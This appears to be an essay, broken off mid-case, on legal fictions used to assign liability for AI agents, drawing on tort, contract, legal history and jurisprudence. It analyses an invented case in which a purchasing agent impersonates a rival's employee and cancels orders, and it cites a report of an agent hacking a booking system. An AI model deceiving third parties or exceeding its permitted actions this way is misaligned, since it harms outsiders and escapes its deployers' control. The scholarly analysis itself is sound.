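# Legal fictions for assigning responsibility when AI agents act

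## What goes wrong when an AI agent causes harm, and the legal terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world, such as sending messages or placing orders, with little or no human approval of each step. Judges did not develop their rules with such software in mind, so lawyers usually treat it as if it were a tool, an employee, a company or a person. Each of these comparisons is a legal fiction, a statement that courts treat as true in order to reach a legal result, although they know it to be false or have not tested it. Courts and legislatures can use these fictions to assign responsibility for what an AI agent does, and the fiction they choose determines who pays when the agent causes harm.

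In an invented case, a wholesaler with assets of $30 million runs an AI purchasing agent. A software firm worth $5 million built the agent on a model that a large AI laboratory had trained. The wholesaler gives the agent an operating account of $200,000 and tells it to secure scarce stock. The agent poses as a rival's employee and cancels the rival's orders, and the rival loses $6 million. Nobody at the wholesaler, the software firm or the laboratory ordered or foresaw the deception.

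The agent's account would cover one thirtieth of the loss. The software firm would go bankrupt before it had paid in full. The wholesaler and the laboratory could both afford to pay, but the rival would need a legal ground for making them do so.

### Contract, tort and fault

Contract law enforces promises between the parties who made them. The rival has contracts with its suppliers but none with the wholesaler, the software firm or the laboratory. It may have a claim against a supplier that accepted a forged cancellation, but winning would only shift the loss to another innocent business. Against everyone else it must rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a promise.

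Torts differ in what the injured party has to prove about the defendant. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* sets out a scale from strict liability through negligence and recklessness to knowing or intentional wrongdoing. Strict liability requires no fault. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* gives the stock example of an escaped tiger, whose owner is liable if it bites someone, however secure the cage was. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Recklessness and intention are more serious kinds of fault, and they depend on the defendant's mental state, meaning what the person knew, wanted or chose to ignore.

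Courts cannot observe intent directly. They infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds, according to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of work by the scholars Gervais and Nay. But a company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and in the purchasing case none of them had any.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, deals with fraud and interference with economic interests separately from unintentionally caused economic loss. Fraud and interference ordinarily require a deceiver with a guilty mental state, and the only deceiver here is a program that nobody can sue. The rival is therefore left with negligence, although fraud and interference look like the more natural claims for a forged cancellation.

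### Why negligence may reach none of the three firms

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists the five things American courts require for a negligence claim: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation (a close enough link between the carelessness and the harm) and an injury.

The rival's first difficulty is that it has lost only money, which lawyers call pure economic loss. If a careless trucker destroys a bridge and a restaurant on the far side loses its customers, the restaurant generally recovers nothing from the trucker, as Farnsworth (2016) explains in *The Economic Loss Rule*. Some state courts have generalised from such cases to a broad rule against recovering pure economic loss in negligence. Chief Justice Hecht of the Texas Supreme Court defended the restriction as a more definite limit on liability than foreseeability. Farnsworth considers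 the broad rule a mistake because its many exceptions, such as those for clients suing their lawyers or accountants, obscure the reasons behind it. He would bar a narrower set of claims and decide the rest by asking whether the parties could have protected themselves by contract and whether liability would extend without limit. The rival does fairly well under that approach, since it could hardly have bargained with a stranger about forged messages, and there is one victim with one known loss. In a state with the broad rule, however, it could lose before anyone had examined the agent.

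Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin leave out foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists, but Abungu reports that the great majority of states consider it, and that most of those look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. The answer then depends on how broadly the risk is described. The rival will say that an agent ordered to find scarce goods may foreseeably cheat, while the defendants will say that nobody could have predicted this agent impersonating this employee. Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from the narrow description, because they made AI agents opaque by choosing performance over interpretability. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would have to be extended to help a firm that had lost only money.

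Reported incidents are also weakening the defence. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get the user into a full fitness class. A wholesaler that deploys a purchasing agent after reading such reports will find it harder to claim that it did not foresee the agent cheating.

Under the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, a wholesaler that could have foreseen a harm is negligent only if preventing it would have cost less than the expected harm (Herbosch, 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*). Suppose having an employee approve the agent's outgoing messages would cost $50,000 a year. If a reasonable wholesaler would have put the yearly chance of a $6 million deception at one in a thousand, the expected harm is $6,000 a year, and the wholesaler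 was not negligent in skipping the approvals. If the chance was one in fifty, the expected harm is $120,000 a year, and skipping them was negligent. For a new kind of software, there may be no good evidence on which estimate is closer to the truth.

The software firm can also argue that careful testing might have missed the problem anyway. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance, calculated as the whole loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. If proper testing would have had a 40 per cent chance of revealing that the agent might impersonate people, the firm would owe $2.4 million, which it could pay. This is only a proposal for AI cases, and without it the rival must show that the carelessness probably caused the loss.

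The laboratory is furthest from the harm. It trained a general-purpose model, but the software firm's design and the wholesaler's instruction both came between that training and the forged cancellations, so its lawyers would argue that the harm was too remote from anything it did. Product liability, the body of law that holds makers responsible for defective goods, helps the rival less than one might expect. Strict liability applies to manufacturing flaws, but Herbosch notes that most bad outputs stem from training, which courts usually treat as a matter of design and judge by a test close to negligence. Product liability also developed around dangerous products, such as toasters that explode. Farnsworth treats a toaster that merely fails to toast as a matter for contract law, and the rival bought nothing from either developer. The law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed by Axios, does not expect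 judges who see AI as useful to society to hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

Each of the three firms therefore has a respectable defence, and nothing prevents all three defences from succeeding together.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Philosophers call that outcome a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that the maker and operator of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, on the grounds that users and developers lack full control, developers cannot foresee the agent's behaviour, and the agent has neither legal personhood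 nor intent. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, describes a similar gap in German contract law. If autonomous software causes a breach of contract and the operator can show that it violated no obligation of its own, the other party bears the loss.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias's gap a gap in culpability, which traditionally requires intention, foreseeability and control. They describe three other gaps, which arise when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that came from an opaque system, when a public agency cannot explain its decisions to citizens, and when an engineer never feels obliged to prevent harm. They argue that the problem is older than learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies had long produced acts for which no one could be blamed. They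 worry that people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to be careful, and that their victims are less likely to receive compensation.

Sceptics reply that most of these gaps are problems of proof. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of someone who treads in chewing gum. The person who dropped it is long gone but still deserves the blame, so somebody is responsible even if nobody knows who. Similarly, the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 involved open doors, a sleeping crewman and a poor design, so investigators had trouble dividing the blame, although much blame was deserved. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes a separate term, "epistemic responsibility gap", for difficulty in identifying who is to blame.

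The law has familiar ways of dealing with problems of proof. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining how the software works. The European Union considered going further by presuming a causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm, but did not adopt the idea.

As for control, the chapter with the chewing gum compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy. A driver who hits a cyclist during a seizure has no control of the car, but is still responsible because they knew the risk and decided to drive. A wholesaler that lets an agent write to suppliers unsupervised has made a similar decision. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences are truly unforeseeable, which again raises the question of how broadly to describe them.

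The sceptics are right about much of this, but their reply addresses blame better than compensation. The rule against recovering pure economic loss does not depend on the strength of the evidence, so a rival that could document every step from the model's training to the forged message might still recover nothing. The chapter also suggests that a gap may be harmless because a programmer can repair the system and prevent a repetition, but a repair would not recover the rival's $6 million.

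### Legal persons and legal agents

If no human or company is held responsible for the deception, one option is to hold the software responsible. The software would then have to be a legal person, which is anything, human or not, that courts treat as having rights and duties, such as a company. A legal agent is someone with authority to act for another, the principal, so that the act binds the principal. For example, a lawyer who negotiates a contract for a client is a legal agent. Computer scientists use "agent" for any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, so we can't infer the software's legal status from the name "AI agent".

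*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) describes legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements that legislators and courts can grant in different combinations. An infant has the protections of a person but cannot run a business. A company can own property, make contracts and sue, although it has no body to protect. In the American South before the Civil War, courts punished enslaved people for crimes while the law treated them as property, so they bore the legal burdens of personhood without its rights. Cruelty laws protect animals, but lawyers do not class animals as persons.

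A legislature could therefore let the purchasing agent make contracts without letting it own anything, or give it duties but no rights. Some combinations work badly. Kurki observes that tort liability presupposes the ability to own property. If a court ordered the agent to pay $6 million and the agent owned nothing, the rival could never collect. If the agent owned the $200,000 account, the rival would collect that and still be $5.8 million short.

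### Accountability, and how it disappears

A court can thus name a responsible party without helping the victim, so accountability is a better measure of these proposals than formal liability. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites a fuller definition, from the political scientist Olsen, that also includes establishing the facts and assigning causality. A victim will also want compensation. Accountability for an AI agent's act therefore has four parts: the victim or a court can identify someone behind the act, make them explain it, make them pay compensation, and sanction them in a way that changes conduct.

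One of these parts can be present without the others. The rival may know whose agent cancelled its orders and still get no explanation. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads a task over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. An insurer might pay the rival in full while the wholesaler goes on giving its agents the same instructions. Deleting the agent does little to punish the wholesaler if an identical copy can start work the next morning.

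Accountability laundering is the loss of any of these four parts through an arrangement that removes consequences from those who controlled an act without placing them on anyone able to bear them. It does not require bad faith. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes an earlier, related idea, "agency laundering", in which people obscure their own moral responsibility for the results of their decisions by using technology in making them. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) fears that legal personhood for AI would make this official by letting people say that the system did it.

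### Five answers to the purchasing case

Lawyers and scholars have proposed five main ways of treating an AI agent. The oldest treats the agent as an instrument, so the wholesaler would be regarded as having cancelled the rival's orders itself, just as if one of its buyers had typed the messages. The second would treat the agent like an employee or a legal agent and make the wholesaler answer for wrongs the agent commits in the course of its work. The third would make the agent a legal person that owes the damages itself, backed by its own assets or insurance. The fourth would have the agent act through a company, which would hold the money, make the contracts and owe the damages. The fifth would have courts look past the agent and hold responsible the people at the wholesaler, the software firm and the laboratory who shaped what it did.

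## How jurists have explained and judged legal fictions

Under all five answers, a judge would reason about software by comparing it to something more familiar. Judges made such comparisons for centuries before software existed, and jurists have long argued about whether they should. An English example and a Roman one show how a fiction works.

### The invented tenants of English land law

In late medieval England, someone claiming land that another person occupied had to use a group of lawsuits called the real actions, which were slow and full of technical traps. A tenant thrown off leased land could instead sue in ejectment, which was quicker, and from about 1500 the courts would put a successful tenant back in possession. Landowners wanted to use ejectment too, but only tenants could bring it.

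At first, claimants staged the necessary facts. The claimant went onto the land, leased it to a friend and left him there until someone turned him out. The friend then sued. To decide whether the lease was valid, the court had to decide whether the claimant had owned the land, which was the real dispute.

In the seventeenth century, Chief Justice Rolle allowed claimants to allege a lease and an eviction without staging them. Suppose Smith claimed a farm that Jones occupied. Smith's lawyer wrote out a claim in the name of John Doe, alleging that Smith had leased Doe the farm and that Richard Roe had thrown Doe out. Neither Doe nor Roe existed. The lawyer delivered the papers to Jones with a friendly letter, signed in Roe's name, saying that Roe had no claim to the farm and would not defend the case, so Jones had better do so or lose possession. Jones then asked the court to let him take Roe's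 place, and the court agreed on condition that he admit the lease, Doe's entry and the eviction, none of which had happened. The only question left for trial was whether Smith's title was good enough to grant a lease.

The fiction deceived nobody in the courtroom, because the judges imposed the condition that made it work. Lawyers could still describe ejectment as an action for tenants while landowners all over the country used it. Parliament abolished most of the real actions in 1833 and ended the use of the fictitious parties Doe and Roe in 1852.

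Doe, the tenant Smith had invented, could not pay Jones's legal costs if Smith lost, so the court's order made Smith liable for them. The courts took longer to prevent claimants from suing repeatedly. Each lawsuit alleged a new lease, so a claimant who had lost could invent another and sue again over the same farm. In one dispute, the House of Lords stopped the repeated suits in the early eighteenth century, after five trials.

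### The foreigner treated as a Roman citizen

Roman statutes on theft and wrongful damage covered citizens, but foreigners in Rome also stole things and had things stolen from them. A magistrate called the praetor dealt with this in the formula, a short written instruction to the private citizen who would judge the case. The jurist Gaius gives an example in his *Institutes*, a second-century textbook that the Ames Foundation publishes in translation. Lucius Titius has lost a golden cup and accuses a foreigner, Dio, of stealing it or helping the thief. In the formula, the praetor tells the judge to consider whether Dio would have to make amends as a thief "if he were a Roman citizen".

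The praetor used the same device when the foreigner was the victim. In the cup case Dio is the defendant, so the fiction takes away an excuse. Dio counted as a citizen only for the purposes of that lawsuit, and the praetor allowed this only where he thought it fair to extend the action to foreigners.

Again, nobody was meant to believe anything untrue. The formula is not false, because it states what would follow if Dio were a citizen without saying that he is one. Later writers often describe Roman fictions more harshly, as false statements that the other side had no right to dispute. That description better fits an English example in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions* (Stern, 2017), a plea stating that Bordeaux was in London. English courts accepted the statement so that they could hear a case that would otherwise have gone to France.

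Gaius also describes a fiction that stopped debtors from escaping their debts by changing their legal status. Some changes, such as a man's adoption into another family, wiped out his earlier debts, but the praetor let creditors sue as if the change had never happened. A business that moves a risky AI agent into a company with no assets may be hoping for a similar escape.

### Bentham and Maine on changing the law by pretending

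Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and law reformer, defined a fiction of law as a "wilful falsehood, having for its object the stealing legislative power". On this view, Rolle and his colleagues gave landowners a new lawsuit without the authority to do so, and because they pretended to be applying the old rule, they never had to defend the change in public. If the change was good, Parliament could have made it openly.

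Bentham also suspected the judges' motives. English courts competed for business, and judges earned fees from it. The Court of King's Bench took ordinary disputes from the Court of Common Pleas by accepting a false allegation that the defendant was in the custody of its marshal.

Critics who call legal fictions false have a weak case that the fictions deceived the lawyers who used them, but a stronger case that they misled the public. Jones, the farmer, received a letter from one man who did not exist about the eviction of another, and he needed to hire a lawyer to find out that his farm was at stake.

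Bentham thought that words like "right" and "duty" name nothing that anyone can point to. He explained them by rewriting the whole sentence as a statement about people and what will happen to them, a method he called paraphrasis. "Jones has a duty to pay" becomes something like "officials will take Jones's property if he does not pay". In the invented purchasing case, "The AI agent is liable for $6 million" has to become a sentence about whose money the court's officers will take. If they can take only what is in the agent's own account, the liability is mostly nominal.

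*Surviving Fictions* points out that the English courts produced a very successful new fiction in 1857, twenty-five years after the death of Bentham, who considered inventing one a crime and did not expect anyone to do it again. In *Collen v Wright*, a land agent had honestly but wrongly believed that he had authority to lease out a farm. The court held that anyone who claims to act for another impliedly promises that the authority exists. The agent had never actually made this promise, but the fiction allowed the disappointed tenant to recover from the agent's estate.

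Henry Maine, the English legal historian, was more forgiving of fictions than Bentham. In a passage of *Ancient Law* (1861) that Stern reproduces, he applied the term "legal fiction" to any assumption that conceals, or pretends to conceal, a change in a legal rule whose wording stays the same. Ejectment fits this definition exactly. Maine regarded fictions as the earliest of three ways in which law catches up with society. The second was equity, a separate body of principles that openly claims to override the old rules, and the third was legislation. Early societies wanted better rules but hated the idea of changing them, and fictions let them improve the rules without appearing to change them. Maine thought Bentham had missed this by dismissing fictions as fraud.

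The two men disagreed less about fictions in their own time. Maine believed that fictions had outlived their usefulness and that modern societies should not need such a crude device. He complained that they hide the rule actually in force behind one that no longer applies, so nobody can tell where the real rule fits or arrange the law in a sensible order.

His definition also covers much ordinary judging. Judges and barristers argue every case as though an existing rule already applies, and once the judgment is published they admit that the law has changed. The first judge to hold a wholesaler liable for its AI agent's lies will probably write as if existing law had already settled the question, explaining that the wholesaler used an instrument or had something like an employee. Legislatures can avoid such fictions more easily than courts can.

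### Vaihinger's "as if" and Kelsen's reply

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger argued in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911) that other fields use fictions as law does. Mathematicians, for example, treat a curve as if it consisted of infinitely many tiny straight lines, although they know that it does not. Unlike a scientist testing a hypothesis that may be true, someone who uses a fiction knows that it is false and keeps it for as long as it gives useful results. One of Vaihinger's legal examples was a rule of German commercial law that treated a buyer who did not return goods in time as if he had accepted them.

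The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen replied in 1919 that this rule contains no falsehood. The legislature was ordering buyers who keep goods too long to pay for them, as buyers who accept goods must, rather than reporting that they had accepted the goods. The words "as if" were a short way of attaching the consequences of one situation to another. An order can be foolish or unjust, but it can't be false, because it doesn't describe anything. Kelsen kept the word "fiction" for certain ideas of legal theorists, such as the idea that a legal person exists apart from the rules about it.

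If Kelsen is right, a statute that makes businesses pay for their AI agents' wrongs "as if" the agents were employees says nothing false. A court without such a statute is in a different position. *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* (2010) sets out the view of the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who gives the example of a judge who lets a group sue although only legal persons have that right and the group is not one. Perelman calls this a fiction because it contradicts the law as it stands. Bentham's objection still holds in a narrower form, because a court that pretends someone has met the law's conditions changes those conditions without saying so.

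Kelsen's reply also works better for statements of legal consequences than for explanations. "The wholesaler must pay as if it had lied" is an order, but a newspaper reader, a juror or a manager at the wholesaler may well take "The AI agent intended to deceive the suppliers" as a finding of fact.

### Fuller on remembering that a fiction is false

In essays first published in 1930, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the definition that most later writers start from. As Stern quotes it, a fiction is either a statement that its author is at least partly aware is false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful. The first half of the definition separates fictions from mistakes. Fuller held that fictions also differ from lies, because their authors do not mean to deceive.

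Fuller argued that statements about legal relations can be false. One example is the common law's claim that husband and wife were one person. Courts have the power to create rights, so they could have made a couple legally one by treating them as one, but Fuller replied that they never actually did. A wife could stand trial for murder by herself, for example, and a court would not hang her husband for it. The claim therefore misdescribed the law itself. To test a label like this, one has to compare it with everything courts do to the people or things that carry it.

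Fuller called a fiction live while its users still notice the gap between the words and the facts. It dies when the words take on a new meaning that closes the gap, a change that does little harm. "A company is a person" has mostly died in this way. Lawyers gave "person" the additional meaning of a holder of rights and duties, and in that sense the statement is true.

Fuller worried about a different kind of forgetting, in which people keep using the words in their old sense and start to believe them. He held that a fiction is completely safe only while its users are fully aware that it is false. *Constitutional Fictions* compares fictions, as Fuller saw them, to scaffolding that builders take down when the work is done, but argues that they have become more than the "awkward patch" he had in mind.

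Petroski (2013) points out in *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language* that Fuller also considered legal fictions one case of something that happens in many specialised vocabularies. In software engineering, for example, an engineer might write that an agent "decided" to cancel the rival's orders as shorthand for what the program did, and colleagues will understand it that way. When a manager repeats the sentence in court, it can sound like evidence that the software made the decision and therefore nobody at the wholesaler did.

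### Presumptions and deeming clauses

A presumption resembles a fiction. It directs a court to accept one fact once someone has proved another. Courts commonly presume, for example, that a person missing for seven years is dead. This may well be true, and the presumption fails if the person turns up alive. The European Union's abandoned rule about AI and causation was a presumption, since a defendant could have defeated it with evidence. A rule that treats John Doe as a tenant is a fiction, because everyone knows from the start that Doe does not exist.

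Some presumptions are conclusive, which means that no evidence can defeat them. The common law conclusively presumed that a child under seven could not form a criminal intent, so a prosecutor could not use proof that a particular six-year-old was capable of it. A conclusive presumption works as a fiction in every case where it is false, and the court never finds out which cases those are. If a legislature conclusively presumed that a deployer intended whatever its AI agent did, a wholesaler could not escape responsibility by showing that it had forbidden its agent to deceive, as it could under an ordinary presumption.

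A deeming clause states that one thing "shall be deemed" to be another. It is the clearest example of what Kelsen had in mind, because the legislature makes the new rule openly. Judges still have to decide how far the fiction extends. In *Ex parte Walton* (1881), an English appeal court considered a statute that deemed a bankrupt tenant's lease to have been surrendered. The court held that judges must ask for what purposes, and between which people, such a fiction applies, and it read the clause to protect the rights of outsiders. If a legislature deemed an AI agent to be a company's employee, judges would likewise have to decide whether the fiction applied only to compensating victims or also to payroll tax and unfair dismissal.

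### Is a company a fiction, a real being or a label?

Jurists have argued longest over the fiction that companies and other organised groups are persons. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny held in the 1840s that only human beings are persons by nature, because only they have a will of their own. In his view, the law can treat a group as a person, mainly so that it can own property, but this is a pure fiction. The group has no will, so it cannot commit a wrong, and its managers act for it much as a guardian acts for a small child.

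Otto von Gierke rejected all of this. He held that an organised group is a living unity, with members and a will of its own, that exists before the law recognises it. Such a group, he reasoned, acts through its officers as a human acts through their hands, so it can also do wrong and be held liable for it. The dispute mattered in practice because Germany was drafting its civil code. The final code makes an association liable for harm that its board causes in carrying out its duties, but does not settle which theory of personality is correct.

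The American philosopher Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, thought that both sides were wrong to assume that something must have an inner quality, such as a will, before the law can treat it as a person. In his view, "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, which is in effect a unit that bears rights and duties. Lawyers can call a company a person without expecting it to resemble a human being, just as people can call a wine dry without expecting it to behave like a dry solid.

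Dewey answered the objection that on this view a tree could be a person. He said that having rights and duties changes how human beings and companies behave but not how trees behave, and that people can observe this difference without a theory of the will. An AI agent is a harder case. It may well act differently if its instructions mention a penalty, but then whoever wrote the instructions caused the change. Making the agent liable for damages would change its conduct only if somebody had designed or trained it to take that liability into account.

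Most of Dewey's article is history, and it gives evidence against the idea that a theory of personality leads to any particular result. He traces the fiction theory to Pope Innocent IV in the thirteenth century, relying on Gierke, who was not a neutral source. Innocent held that a group of clergy could not be excommunicated because it had neither a body nor a will. Dewey thought the clergy gained nothing from this, since the punishment fell on each member individually. Centuries later, the same theory did help the shareholders of business corporations, who were numerous, changeable and hard to reach. Dewey wrote that corporations had it "both ways", because courts could cite their fictitious character to excuse them from some obligations while still recognising their title to property.

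The real-entity theory did not consistently favor one side either. Lawyers used it both to raise the dignity of trade unions and to make them easier to sue. In the Taff Vale case of 1901, the House of Lords allowed a railway company to sue a union in the union's own name over a strike, and the union had to pay £23,000 in damages. People who wanted to protect union funds argued that a union was only a collection of workers, who individually owned nothing worth taking, but people who wanted to weaken collective bargaining could use the same argument. Among writers on government, Léon Duguit denied that the state was a person and Ernest Barker insisted that it was, yet both wanted it to answer for the acts of its officials.

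According to Mark's *The Personification of the Business Corporation in American Law*, American lawyers lost interest in the argument after the Second World War and turned to economics and to how organisations behave. Recent work on AI has revived some of the old questions. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) point out that "fictional" comes from a Latin word for making, so a fictional person is one the law has made, and it can be as real as money. They distinguish fictional persons from natural persons, whom the law only recognises and whose rights rest on facts about them, such as their dignity. Here they disagree with Dewey. If they are right, a legislature can decide whether a company may own land, but it cannot settle by definition whether a being has dignity.

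### Does Dewey's argument make the label harmless?

Dewey's history shows that no label guarantees a result. Still, the purchasing case gives reason to doubt that legislators can call an AI agent whatever they like.

Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence law, "An AI agent is a legal person", without specifying who pays for the harm an agent causes. A judge hearing the rival's $6 million claim would have to decide that. Legal persons ordinarily pay their own debts and not each other's, so the judge would probably start with the agent's $200,000 account, and the rival would need a further argument to reach the wholesaler's $30 million. If the sentence were instead "An AI agent is an employee of whoever deploys it", the judge would start with the wholesaler, because employers ordinarily pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The forged cancellations are the same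 in both cases, but the change of label raises the amount the rival could seek without further argument by $5.8 million.

Labels have this effect because legislatures never foresee everything, and judges fill the gaps with whatever usually goes with the word. In an example from Dewey's material, American courts held that a business corporation was a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects persons against the states, and eventually reasoned that these artificial beings had the natural rights of individuals.

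A label does not always have such a large effect. In 1889, the British Parliament provided that "person" in its statutes would normally include any body of persons, incorporated or not. Dewey cites the historian F. W. Maitland, who remarked years later that he had not heard of this provision having any effect. Other rules already settled most of the questions it might have affected.

If the legislature had written "whoever deploys an AI agent pays for the wrongs it commits in its work", the rival would collect from the wholesaler whatever anyone called the agent. Dewey's argument holds in that situation. He wanted lawyers to put the idea of personality aside until they had dealt with the concrete facts and relations, and he thought that keeping the word would "then do no great harm". He did not extend that assurance to lawyers who choose the word first and leave the consequences to the courts.

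### How to judge a fiction

These writers disagree about what a fiction is, but their questions for judging one matter more. Bentham and Dewey would both start with the fiction's result. For an AI agent, this means asking who ends up paying the $6 million and whether anyone has a reason to behave differently next time. The requirement that Smith pay Jones's costs passes this test because it makes a real landowner pay.

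Bentham and Maine would then ask whether a plain rule could achieve the same thing, and often it can. Stern describes the old doctrine of attractive nuisance, under which a court would treat a trespassing child as if the owner of a dangerous pool or machine had invited the child onto the land. The American Law Institute later stated a rule that requires owners to take reasonable care to protect children from such dangers, without relying on a pretended invitation. A fiction is easier to justify when a court must decide a case and no legislature has acted.

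It also matters whether judges can set a fiction aside when it stops serving its purpose. The praetor used the citizenship fiction only where it was fair, and the court in *Ex parte Walton* applied the fiction that a lease had been surrendered only to the people it concerned. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) call for a similarly limited fiction for AI. Their "permeable" fiction lets a court look through the machine to the people behind it, whereas an opaque one stops at the machine.

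Fuller's warning raises the question of who gains when people forget that the fiction is false. Nobody gained much from believing in John Doe, because Smith still had to prove his title and pay if he lost. But a wholesaler would gain a great deal if judges came to believe that its purchasing agent had decided for itself, because the wholesaler could then keep the scarce stock and leave the rival to pursue the agent.

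## The view that an AI agent is an instrument of whoever uses it

On the instrument view, the purchasing agent matters no more to the rival's case than a keyboard would. Judges and legislators in several countries have started from this view, often without much discussion. The view works well for contracts but less well for wrongs that depend on what somebody knew.

### Why people should answer for their software

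Damages and punishment change conduct because the people who face them have something to lose. An AI purchasing agent has no savings, liberty or reputation. A judgment against it will either have no effect or fall on the people who fund its account, so the court might as well name them. These people chose to use the software and keep the profit when it does well. They can also restrict it, insure against its mistakes or switch it off. Much of this is also true of the developers who sell it. The law firm Baker Botts reaches the same conclusion from IBM's 1979 observation about computers. It argues that if a machine that makes decisions cannot be accountable, whoever built, modified or deployed it has to be.

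Supporters of this view must explain why AI agents seem so unlike other instruments. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, argues that people confuse unpredictability with autonomy. Random events surprise people too, but nobody concludes that a person caused them. The essay attributes part of the confusion to the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a chess computer's moves by treating it as if it wanted to win. Dennett sometimes presented this as a useful pretence and sometimes wrote that certain computers really are intentional systems. Some legal theorists have since used the idea to argue that software can be an agent in law. If the essay is right, they have come to believe a fiction that others adopted for convenience, as Fuller feared. The essay endorses the philosopher Mary Midgley's claim that nobody can treat the same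 thing as both a tool and a colleague.

### Contracts that no human reads

A contract requires agreement, and two programs trading overnight do not agree as people do. Courts had mostly resolved this difficulty before computers existed, by looking at outward conduct instead of private thoughts. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, cites *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case of 1954. A man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking, and the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he was serious. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning applied similar reasoning to a ticket machine. The owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in.

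The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, extends this reasoning to "electronic agents", which are programs that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each one. The name does not make them legal agents. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the resulting terms. A program and a human can also form one, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the website will then complete the sale. The act's official comments call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, but add that courts might need to reinterpret the definition if software came to act autonomously and not just automatically.

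The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents took part in forming it. This rule applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, so a judge has to look outside the Act to determine whose action it was. Gervais and Nay read the two statutes together to mean that the decision to deploy a system for transactions supplies the necessary intent.

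The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, provides a fuller set of rules. A model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Under article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was, the court follows it. Otherwise, the court attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

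The user may be hard to identify when one company runs the system, another configures it and a third benefits. Under the official guide, judges should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. They may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from the action, as well as the type of contract and the customs of the trade. The user need not have known what the system was doing at each step.

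Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits this rule. Suppose the purchasing agent agrees to pay $14 each for parts that normally cost $10. The wholesaler has to pay, because the supplier had no reason to suspect anything. If the agent agrees to pay $10,000 each, the wholesaler can avoid paying by showing that it could not reasonably have expected the order and that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler did not expect it. Businesses can also agree to divide the risk differently. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, offers standard terms for such contracts.

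UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and the drafters avoided the word "decision" in article 5 in case it suggested otherwise. Article 7 identifies the person behind an action but leaves the consequences, including liability, to other law. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine what a user knew or intended when a machine acted, but left that to judges. Article 10 prevents a party from escaping a legal duty solely because it used an automated system. These rules concern the formation and performance of contracts, so they do not determine whether someone outside the contract who suffers a loss can claim damages.

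### What the programmer knew in *Quoine v B2C2*

Judges in Singapore have already had to decide what a user knew when its software acted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped making new offers, and by 19 April the existing ones had run low. That day, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and began buying ether for them at the best available price.

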